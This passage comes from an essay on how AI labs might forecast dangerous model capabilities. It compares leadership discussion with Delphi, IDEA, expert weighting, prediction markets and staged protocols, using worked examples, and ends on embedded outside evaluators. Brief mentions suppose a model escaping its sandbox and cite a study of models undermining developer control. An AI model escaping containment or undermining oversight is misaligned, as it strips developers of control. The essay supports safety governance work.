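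Leaders could use the same method for a hacking forecast. Suppose they estimate an 80% chance that a training run finishes by March, a 50% chance that the model then masters every separate step of an intrusion, and, if it does, a 50% chance that it can combine the steps without help. Multiplying the three gives 20%. The executives know most about the schedule and the evaluators about the steps, so each can correct a different part of the estimate. This is probably the best reason to have them talk, but it requires them to write down numbers, and leadership deliberation as labs practise it doesn't require that.

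### Vague and urgent questions

Fixed questions work badly when nobody yet knows what to ask. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, but these results don't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

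People in a discussion can revise a question as they learn what it means. Amodei complained to Patel that people had confused AI writing 90% of the lines of code with AI removing the need for 90% of software engineers. There are other possibilities between those two, such as AI doing 90% of an engineer's present tasks from start to finish. Someone in a meeting can ask which one the speaker means, whereas a survey writer has to foresee the confusion for the answers to be useful.

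The same confusion can go unnoticed in meetings, however. Five executives may agree that the next model "probably won't automate research" while each means something different by automating research. If nobody has to write a resolvable question, they may not notice until the model is finished. A sensible lab would use discussion to find the right question, but it would still have to decide who should answer it.

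The speed argument for deliberation is stronger in an emergency. If a model escapes from its sandbox, leaders have to decide within minutes or hours whether to shut down related work. Amodei told Patel he worries that he will have to make some critical decision in two minutes from a half-page memo, on a day with thirty other decisions. But two minutes is too short for either structured elicitation or a serious discussion. A lab could keep recent forecasts ready for emergencies. Most large training runs give months of notice, enough for a survey and several meetings.

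### Who answers for the decision

Leaders who set a forecast themselves can be held accountable if a release goes badly, by having to resign or appear in court. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. The argument for deliberation is that people who expect to take the blame will examine the evidence more carefully, while a leader who receives a finished number can use it to avoid blame.

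A leader who has worked through the evidence also knows what the forecast depends on. If the group settled on 8% because a training method seemed unlikely to work on larger models, its members will know to reconsider as soon as it does work, while someone who remembers only the number may not.

Leaders can still overrule a survey and answer for the result, and a dated record of what their experts believed may even help them prove that they took reasonable care. The threat of blame is also an imperfect safeguard, since much of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up", and Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Leaders who stand to gain from a release have a reason to judge the danger improbable, even if they are accountable for the forecast.

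### What the case has to show

For deliberation to be the better method, leaders' extra information, and whatever they gain by talking, must outweigh the independence they lose. A simple model shows how large that loss can be. Suppose each of n people forecasts the date at which an ability will arrive. Each has a typical error of s months, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is then

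√(s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)).

Adding people reduces the part of the error that differs between them but not the part they share. The numbers below are invented, except for the 31% improvement in the last line, which comes from Buenos Aires. In the model, the leaders' agreed view is the average of their individual views after talking.

| Who forecasts | One person's error | Correlation | Group's error |
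|---|---|---|---|
| Ten staff, separately | 10 months | 0.2 | 5.3 months |
| Five leaders, separately | 8 months | 0.2 | 4.8 months |
| Five leaders, after talk that only makes them agree | 8 months | 0.8 | 7.3 months |
| Five leaders, after talk that also improves each view | 5.5 months | 0.8 | 5.1 months |

The leaders start with better information, and they remain slightly more accurate than the staff if discussion improves each leader's forecast. If discussion only makes them agree, they do worse than ten less informed people who don't confer. In this example, the leaders do best by answering separately. Discussion would have to cut each leader's error by about 35%, to 5.2 months, to match the accuracy of their separate answers.

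The comparison also depends on what the staff know. If leaders can brief the ten employees well enough to bring each one's error down to 8 months, the employees' combined error falls to 4.2 months, lower than any group's in the table. Leaders' extra information is therefore a reason for them to make the forecast themselves only when they cannot pass it on.

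## The case for structured elicitation

When people forecast separately, some of their errors fall in opposite directions and partly cancel when the forecasts are averaged. Structured elicitation keeps forecasts separate long enough to get this benefit, and it leaves a dated record that the lab can score. Experiments show fairly clearly that combined estimates beat most individual ones, but it is much less clear how much a structured method improves on an ordinary meeting.

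### Why averages do well

Suppose two engineers forecast how many months a model will need to reach some ability. One says 8, the other says 16, and the answer turns out to be 14. Their errors are 6 and 2 months, so their squared errors are 36 and 4, or 20 on average. The mean of their forecasts is 12, and its squared error is only 4. The improvement of 16 equals the variance of the two forecasts, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. The same relation holds for any group:

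crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

If xᵢ is each person's estimate, x̄ is the mean of the n estimates and t is the truth, then

(x̄ − t)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The proof splits each person's error, xᵢ − t, into the sum of (xᵢ − x̄) and (x̄ − t). Squaring that sum and averaging over everyone gives the variance plus the crowd's squared error, because the cross term averages to zero.

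The mean therefore never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and it does better whenever they differ. This is true even if their errors are related, but then little of the error cancels. If the second engineer had said 10 instead of 16, both would have been too low. Their average squared error would have been 26, the variance 1 and the mean's squared error 25. A lab has this problem when everyone has read the same optimistic memo.

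Discussion affects both the average squared error of individual forecasts and the variance among them. It improves the mean forecast only if it lowers the average squared error by more than it lowers the variance.

The formula compares the crowd with its average member, not its best one. A lab that knew who its best forecaster was could do better by asking that person alone. But Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations do not reliably predict whose estimates will be good, though they help an organiser find candidates. Past accuracy on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have data on that when they start.

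### How the main methods work

The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the late 1940s, replaces the meeting with anonymous rounds of written answers. A facilitator sends everyone the same question, and each person replies alone with an estimate and reasons. The facilitator then shares all the estimates and reasons without names, and people answer again. After two or more rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last answers. An engineer who reads a good argument for 60% can move towards that figure without knowing whether the argument came from a new recruit or the head of research. People with separate pieces of evidence can also combine them, which a single round of averaging would not allow.

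Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) warn in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that Delphi panels may still drift towards conformity, even though their members are anonymous. The facilitator also has a lot of influence because, as the textbook publisher OTexts points out, panel members who never meet rely on the facilitator to pass on important information.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion to the Delphi method. It grew out of the Australian government's need for better decisions about pests and diseases. Participants first research the questions and give private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss the differences with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning, and the facilitator doesn't push for agreement. Each participant then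 gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these using a formula. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back most background data until after the first round, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just read.

For quantities, IDEA uses a four-part question. A lab that wanted to know how many of 40 intrusion tasks its next model would complete by the end of June would ask each person:

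1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first so that people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best guess. People are also less overconfident when they state their own confidence than when the organiser asks for, say, an 80% range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same level of confidence. If B is the best guess, L and U the lowest and highest values, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new limits are

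B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

If someone gives a low estimate of 10, a high estimate of 30 and a best guess of 18, and is 60% confident in that range, the adjusted 80% range is about 7 to 34. Participants see the adjusted range and can correct it in the second round.

A question about a single event, such as "Will the model cross the threshold by June?", needs a different form because few people can say how confident they are in their own probability. For these questions, forecasters using IDEA therefore give three estimates: the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and their best guess.

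Discussion can reduce a group's error, as it did when one group estimated starfish numbers on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one member expected 0.5 or fewer per survey tow, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion the mean fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. Using the median would have limited the outlier's effect without any discussion, but it would have done so even if the outlier had been right.

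Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. Each expert gives a range for every answer, usually with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. The analyst checks how often the truth falls where the expert said it would, and how narrow the ranges are. Experts who are well calibrated and precise get high weights, and those with very poor calibration can get none. If three experts with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put the chance of an event at 40%, 10% and 10%, the weighted forecast is 28%, compared with 20% with equal weights.

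Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite a review of 73 expert studies as evidence that such weights can improve a group's judgement. But the test questions have to resemble the real ones, and experts who help write them can't then answer them. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, about the spread of an oyster parasite, describes a panel of 18 experts who answered 15 test questions. Two international specialists could not join the panel because they had helped write the questions. A lab could base its test questions on unpublished results from its earlier models, but the evaluators who know those results may be the people it most wants to ask.

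In a scored prediction poll, people enter probabilities for many questions, revise them whenever they like and receive a Brier score when each question resolves. When combining the forecasts, the organiser can give more weight to recent ones and to people with better records. Some organisers also "extremise" the combined forecast, moving it away from 50% on the assumption that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. One way is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 8 to 1 (89%), and a forecast of 20% becomes 11%.

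Extremising could be dangerous in a lab that takes a precaution above 15%, because it would push a combined forecast of 20% below that line. It also wouldn't have helped the engineer and the evaluator who each reached 50% from separate evidence and should have reached 80% together, because it leaves a forecast of exactly 50% unchanged. A lab needs a record of past questions to determine how large the adjustment should be, and it will have very few such questions about rare, dangerous abilities.

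An internal prediction market lets employees trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the model crosses the threshold and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 20 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 20%. An employee who believes the chance is 30% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so they have a reason to buy, which raises the price. In a small market, a program can always offer to buy or sell so that people don't have to wait for one another. Companies have run such markets on their own projects. A market updates continuously and gives the most influence to those willing to risk the most, but the price comes without reasons, so a chief executive who sees it fall from 20 to 12 cents overnight may not know which evidence to look at. Green and colleagues describe markets as a "black box" for users, who may find the written arguments from a Delphi panel more reassuring.

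### Eight answers and three combining rules

All of these methods need a rule for combining estimates, and the earlier five-person example showed that this rule can by itself decide whether a lab takes a precaution. Suppose eight staff estimate the chance that the next model will cross a capability threshold at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The lab will take a precaution if the combined forecast is above 15%.

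The mean is 19%. The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, is 10%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the eight results, takes the eighth root and converts back:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × odds₈)^(1/8) ≈ 0.143,

which is a probability of about 12.5%. The last two columns of the table give each rule's Brier score.

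| Forecast | Probability | Precaution? | Score if the model crosses | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19% | Yes | 0.656 | 0.036 |
| Median | 10% | No | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | No | 0.765 | 0.016 |
| Average of the eight people's scores | – | – | 0.693 | 0.073 |

The mean scores 0.037 better than the average member whether or not the model crosses the threshold, a margin equal to the variance of the eight answers. The other two rules do better than the mean if the model stays below the threshold, but worse than the average member if it crosses.

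The eight numbers alone don't show whether the median or the mean is the right rule. Using the median largely discards the evidence of the people who said 40% and 60% if they have seen an alarming test result that the others have not, but using the mean gives their answers too much influence if they have misread the question. A round of discussion can help the panel find out why they disagree. Otherwise, the lab has to rely on how each rule performed on earlier questions.

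The rules also differ in how much extreme answers affect the result. If the most worried person says 95% instead of 60%, the median stays at 10%, but the mean rises to 23% and the geometric mean of odds to 16%, which is enough to trigger the precaution. Confident sceptics also have a large effect on the geometric mean. If the person who said 2% says 0.01% instead, it falls to about 7%, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero.

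The lab therefore has to set both the rule and the panel before anyone answers. The panel matters because leaving out the person who said 60% would lower the mean to 13% and cancel the precaution. A manager who wanted that result could find a reason to say that person was not really an expert. A structured method guards against this better than a meeting only if the lab writes down both choices and keeps to them.

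### Comparisons with meetings

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi was more effective than combining the answers of people who had not interacted. It was less effective in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more effective in five studies, less effective in one and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

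A count of wins does not show how large they were. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010; journal version 2011) also found that two of the studies in the comparison with discussion groups had not measured accuracy on numerical estimates. Without those two, Delphi's record was three wins, one loss and two ties. Rowe and Wright caution that the Delphi used in most laboratory studies differs in important ways from the original. Their review favours structure, but a lab could not use it to estimate how much accuracy to expect from switching to Delphi.

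Graefe and Armstrong then ran one of the most direct tests of meetings against structured methods. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Most groups had four to six members. Some groups held an ordinary meeting and agreed on answers. In the nominal groups, members estimated alone, talked face to face and then estimated alone again, and the researchers took the median. In the Delphi groups, members answered in two rounds on separate computers and saw anonymous figures and comments between rounds. The market groups traded with play money, and the last price served as the group's answer.

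All the groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1% in 1900. The researchers measured how many percentage points off each group's answers were on average.

| Method | Average error | Questions on which it was significantly better or worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 points | Better on two |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 points | Better on one, worse on one |
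| Prediction markets | 7.07 points | Worse on three |
| Meetings | 7.21 points | – |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of meetings, but the overall differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The experiment does count against the idea that any structured method will beat any meeting, since the markets did no better than meetings on any question. Eight specialists had ranked the methods by expected accuracy beforehand, and none expected meetings to beat any of the others.

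Much of the benefit came from combining estimates. The Delphi, nominal and market groups all beat their members' earlier estimates, but only Delphi was significantly better than the mean of those estimates. A lab short of time might therefore get most of the benefit by asking eight people for estimates and averaging them, at least on questions where they all know roughly the same things.

The students had no bosses in the room and little private information to share. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in hierarchical organisations, but they did not test this. People with different evidence might also gain more than the students did from exchanging reasons, whether in a meeting or through Delphi. Earlier experiments on nominal groups conflict. Graefe and Armstrong report that Gustafson and colleagues found nominal groups more accurate than both meetings and Delphi in 1973,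 whereas Fischer found no differences in 1981.

Participants ranked the methods differently from how accurate they were. They rated nominal groups best on most measures and markets worst, and their main complaint about markets was that they were hard to use. Meetings ranked second on most measures, but the people in them had the least confidence in their group's answers, while Delphi participants had the most. These ratings matter to a lab because staff who dislike a procedure may stop taking it seriously, and leaders may ignore a forecast they don't understand.

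*Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term questions. Markets seemed most useful when several members of the group had valid information, which is more likely in a lab than in a group of students estimating percentages.

### Scoring against real events

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested IDEA by asking 76 people, from marine scientists to decision analysts, to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature, river flow and the number of starfish. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, which exchanged comments by email for about ten days. Combined estimates almost always beat individual ones, and both improved after the discussion.

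The study supports combining and revising estimates, but it doesn't show that doing so beats deliberation, because it had no groups that met and agreed on a shared answer. It is more useful as a guide to what goes wrong in practice. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous even though outside agencies had reviewed the wording, which the facilitator noticed because the first-round answers were widely scattered. One question, about stranded turtles, never resolved because the authorities changed how they collected the data. Eighteen of the 76 participants dropped out before the second round.

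The largest test of structured forecasting was a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Researchers developed IDEA further there, but the winner was the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and putting the best forecasters together each improved accuracy. Chang and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of the training over four years and found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training.

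The project also compared markets with scored polls. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and tracked their forecasts of 261 events over two seasons. Which method was more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts. Market prices beat the simple mean, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters and then corrected for underconfidence.

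The team results also support discussion, as long as it takes place within a procedure that still collects and scores individual forecasts. They do not compare teams with senior officials who reach a shared view through discussion. The tournament also supplied hundreds of questions that resolved within months, from which the organisers learned whom to trust and how far to adjust the forecasts. AI forecasters have far less to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. A lab that asks its staff separately would therefore probably find real disagreement to combine, but it could not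 weight forecasters by skill until it had its own record of resolved forecasts.

### IDEA applied to AI risk

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed attempt so far to use IDEA on the dangers of AI models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind they estimate

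expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Forecasters break an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it has worked. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

The team first estimated each number for a world without useful AI, drawing on past attacks, and then asked experts how AI would change it. To tie the answers to something measurable, the team used tasks from hacking benchmarks. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if task X were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. A lab can use the answers to translate a new model's test score into an estimate of harm, but not to predict when a model will reach that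 score. This kind of elicitation therefore mostly helps with L, the loss in the action threshold, and a lab would still need a separate capability forecast.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each person was asked to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a lowest value, a highest value and a level of confidence for each of the 50 estimates. There were two rounds, with an online discussion in between led by superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. If all nine experts completed both rounds, they produced 900 estimates. Each risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from every expert, and the whole process takes weeks or months. To cover the other attacks, the researchers used AI models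 to simulate experts.

The experts roughly agreed about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as how many more criminals would attack or how much damage they would do, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI in the question became more capable. They also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. A fixed procedure made these lapses visible but did not prevent them.

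Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They hope that publishing specific estimates will let other experts say exactly where they disagree. That is an advantage over a verbal assessment, but a lab that has to decide next month whether to release a model cannot wait for experts to resolve their disagreements.

### Too few experts and no outcomes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) collects the main objections, following a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk and governance. Several of its writers, including Murray, had worked on the SaferAI models, so many of the objections come from people who want the approach to succeed.

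The first problem was finding people to ask. Useful estimates require someone who understands both AI and the relevant danger, and few people do. The shortage is likely to be worse in biology than in hacking, because biology has less in common with AI. Superforecasters might fill some of the gaps, but participants could not say whether good general forecasters can judge how much an AI model would help with one technical step of an attack. A lab has plenty of AI experts, and they may be enough for questions about what its next model will be able to do. But the lab needs outsiders for questions about what criminals or terrorists would do with the model, and may have to show them confidential results.

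The workshop's participants also worried about using expert judgement to make up for weak tests. If a benchmark is weak evidence about real attacks, so are expert estimates based on it, and combining nine of them can make the result look better founded than it is. A detailed model makes this worse because its quantities affect one another. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten quantities have 45, yet most current risk models treat all the quantities as independent.

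Nobody can check the most important estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes they concern have not happened. A lab can test whether small changes in the inputs produce large changes in the result, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. These difficulties weaken the claim that structured elicitation is better because the lab can score it. For severe harms, the lab can score only intermediate forecasts, such as whether a model will complete a given set of intrusion tasks. The same difficulties don't favor leadership deliberation, because leaders have the same shortage of evidence and outcomes and usually leave no individual estimates to examine.

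Those intermediate forecasts are also the quickest to collect. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an IDEA exercise and two to six weeks to run it, but their estimates cover up to 20 or 30 questions and experts around the world. Eight employees who answer one clear yes-or-no question, discuss it for an hour and answer again produce only 16 estimates. They can finish in an afternoon if the lab already has a well-written question and a fixed rule for combining the estimates.

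## The case for independent estimates first and a leadership decision after

A lab can combine the two approaches. It asks several people for private estimates, has them discuss why they disagree, and collects revised estimates. Leaders then review the revised estimates, make the decision, and record any departure from them. The private estimates come first because people can't recover their independent views once they have talked as a group.

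### Delaying intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and professors Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony made the best-known argument for this order in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019. They proposed a "mediating assessments protocol" for choices such as whether to buy a rival company. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's essential purposes is "basically to delay intuition".

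The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman redesigned the Israeli Army's interviews for recruits. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted performance badly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, such as sociability and punctuality, and a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best. If leaders are like those interviewers, their judgement can add something to a structured forecast, provided they hold it back until the forecast is finished.

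People tend to form an overall impression quickly, revise it slowly and interpret ambiguous facts to fit it. To avoid this when deciding whether to release a model, leaders following the protocol would first list the few assessments that the decision depends on, which might include how likely the model is to cross a capability threshold, how well the safeguards work and how much harm a delay would do. Staff would then write a chapter on each and end it with a rating based only on the facts in that chapter. For example, the people rating the safeguards would have to ignore any rumour that the model is probably harmless.

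At the decision meeting, leaders would take the chapters in order. For each chapter, they would consider individually whether to accept the proposed rating, then discuss it as a group. Nobody would comment on the release as a whole until all the ratings were on display, unless a fact settled the matter, such as proof that the model had already crossed the threshold. They would then discuss the release and vote.

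The capability forecast would be one of these chapters, and its rating would be a probability. Kahneman and colleagues prefer numbers because people interpret words according to what they already believe. At a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol, people could read the word "strong" in an assessment of a start-up's managers as either praise or doubt.

They advise against giving the assessments fixed weights, because executives reject a mechanical process and because the assessments may affect one another. But executives' resistance is not evidence that a formula would be less accurate, and in the army interviews a simple average beat unaided intuition. A lab could therefore use its action threshold as the default and ask leaders to explain any departure from it.

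There is little direct evidence for the protocol. Dozens of studies support structured job interviews, which employers can test by hiring hundreds of people and seeing how they perform. A lab makes too few decisions about major models to test the protocol this way. People at the venture capital firm credited the protocol with saving time and improving several investments, but they had chosen to use it, and Kahneman and colleagues expected that measuring its effects would take years.

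### How GSK forecasts a drug trial

The drug company GSK has used a similar sequence for go/no-go decisions. It must commit money to large trials before it knows how well a drug works, much as a lab commits computing power before a model exists. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes more than 30 forecasting sessions GSK held in 2015 and 2016.

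The experts usually include members of the project team or doctors who treat the disease, along with a statistician who knows the data. Since many of them want the trial to go ahead, GSK also looks for people with no stake in it. Everyone gets about an hour of training and reviews a dossier of the evidence. One facilitator leads the session, and another takes notes and runs the software.

Each expert privately gives a probability distribution for the size of the drug's effect. GSK prefers that they do this by stacking chips on ranges of possible values, so putting 4 of 20 chips on a range gives it a 20% chance. The experts then see one another's distributions and explain their own. Finally, they agree on what a "Rational Independent Observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. A sceptic can agree to this without adopting it as a personal belief.

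GSK uses the agreed distribution to calculate "assurance", the probability that the next trial will succeed:

assurance = Σ P(success if the effect is e) × P(the effect is e),

where the sum covers every effect e that the drug might have. Suppose the experts give a drug a 20% chance of doing nothing, a 50% chance of a modest effect and a 30% chance of a strong one, and the trial would succeed in 2.5%, 60% and 90% of these cases respectively. The assurance is 0.005 + 0.30 + 0.27, or about 58%. GSK's investment boards see this figure and the distribution behind it at key milestones, and decide whether to fund the next stage. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*, a companion paper from GSK, gives further cases in which the calculation influenced trial designs and board reviews.

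In one case, GSK had to forecast whether a combination of two drugs would work on rhinitis patients in everyday surroundings. It had already worked on patients exposed to controlled amounts of an allergen. A statistical model based on earlier drugs implied about an 80% chance of success, while the distribution that six experts agreed on implied about 55%. The team chose to run its two large trials one after the other instead of together, which limited the loss if the combination failed. Dallow and colleagues call the 80% over-optimistic, but they give no trial results to show that 55% was more accurate.

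Another panel could not agree on how many patients in a rare-disease trial would have a flare-up if they received a placebo on top of their usual treatment. One doctor suspected that colleagues would temporarily cut back that treatment so that patients would flare up and qualify for the trial. These patients would then do well once back on full treatment. Another doctor expected proper training to prevent this. The panel gave the boards two forecasts, one for each assumption, and the team tightened the entry rules. An average would have hidden the reason for the disagreement, and GSK recommends averaging only when the experts' distributions already overlap heavily.

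Most of the evidence of benefit comes from the people who ran the programme. They found that experts examined the evidence more deeply than study teams had before, and the two cases show that the sessions changed plans. But GSK had not yet checked its forecasts against enough finished trials to know how accurate the forecasts were.

### The eight estimates after a discussion

In the earlier example, eight staff gave estimates from 2% to 60% that the next model would cross a capability threshold, and the lab takes a precaution if the combined forecast is above 15%. It could use the following procedure:

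1. Leaders choose the panel, agree on a resolvable question and tell the panel the training plan. They also fix the action threshold and choose the median as the combining rule.
2. Each member privately sends a facilitator an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates and reasons without names, and the panel discusses why they differ.
4. Each member privately sends a revised estimate, and the facilitator takes the median.
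5. Leaders see both sets of estimates and make the decision. If they depart from the median or the action threshold, they record why before anyone knows the outcome.

The median of the first estimates is 10%, so without a discussion the lab would skip the precaution. But the person who said 60% has seen results from an unreleased run, in which a partly trained model completed intrusion tasks that no earlier model had completed. An evaluator points out that the model had received hints, which makes the results a little less alarming. The members then revise their estimates.

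| First estimate | Revised estimate | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | × 5.4 |
| 5% | 15% | × 3.4 |
| 5% | 15% | × 3.4 |
| 10% | 20% | × 2.25 |
| 10% | 20% | × 2.25 |
| 20% | 25% | × 1.3 |
| 40% | 40% | × 1 |
| 60% | 55% | × 0.8 |

The median rises to 20%, above the 15% threshold for action. If the precaution costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 20, the expected loss without it has doubled from 2 to 4, so the lab should now take it. The choice of combining rule no longer affects the decision either. In the first round, only the mean was above 15%, but in the second all three measures are, with the mean at 25% and the geometric mean of odds at 23%.

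The changes in odds help the facilitator check whether people responded to the evidence or just followed the group. The two people at 10% raised their odds from 1:9 to 1:4, which means they treated the new results as 2.25 times as likely if the model will cross the threshold as if it will not. The person at 2% heard the same evidence and raised their odds by a factor of 5.4. The facilitator should ask whether that person learned something else from the discussion or gave in to the group. The median would be 20% either way, because it depends only on the two middle answers.

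Discussion can also remove a false alarm. If the impressive results had come from tasks in the training data, the person at 60% might have dropped to 20%. With everyone else's estimate unchanged, the mean would have fallen from 19% to 14%, and a lab that used the mean would no longer have taken the precaution.

A single outcome cannot show whether the discussion improved the forecast. If the model crosses the threshold, the median's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.64, but if it does not, the score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04. A lab would have to score both rounds on many questions to find out whether its discussions help.

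Leaders can depart from the panel's recommendation for two reasons. They might think the probability is 8% instead of 20%, perhaps because they trust a new training method less than the panel does. Or they might accept 20% but put the cost of the precaution at 5 instead of 3, which raises the action threshold to 25%. The record should state which reason applies, because the outcome can be evidence against their 8% but not against the cost they assign to a delay.

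### Who could run it

The facilitator decides which disagreements to pursue and reports a number that the chief executive may not want to hear. An outsider may find this easier than an employee, but would need to see confidential results and talk freely to staff. Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have had some of that access.

An evaluator embedded in a lab could probably run the whole procedure. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems about as well as the company does, and they should not hold equity in it. Embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and follow decisions about building and deploying models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic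 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

METR has already done similar work at Anthropic, where a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and employee surveys and interviewing about 15 employees to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, though different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Separate estimates would show how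 far people's interpretations differ in such a case, and an evaluator could collect them by ending each interview with the same forecasting question.

OpenAI's arrangements are less suitable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors, whose work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. In the project described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees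 and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

A list of approved employees could change the forecast. If it left out the person who estimated 60%, the panel might never hear about the unreleased run. The other seven panelists gave first estimates with a median of 10%, and they would have little reason to revise them.

The publication rules would be another obstacle. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A panel's forecast consists of employees' opinions, and nobody can independently establish that 20% is the right number. OpenAI could therefore keep the forecast from the public by declining to attest to it, though Apollo could disclose the refusal.

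A panel's estimates could still reach the board, in the same way that an outside assessor's findings will at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid project whose complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

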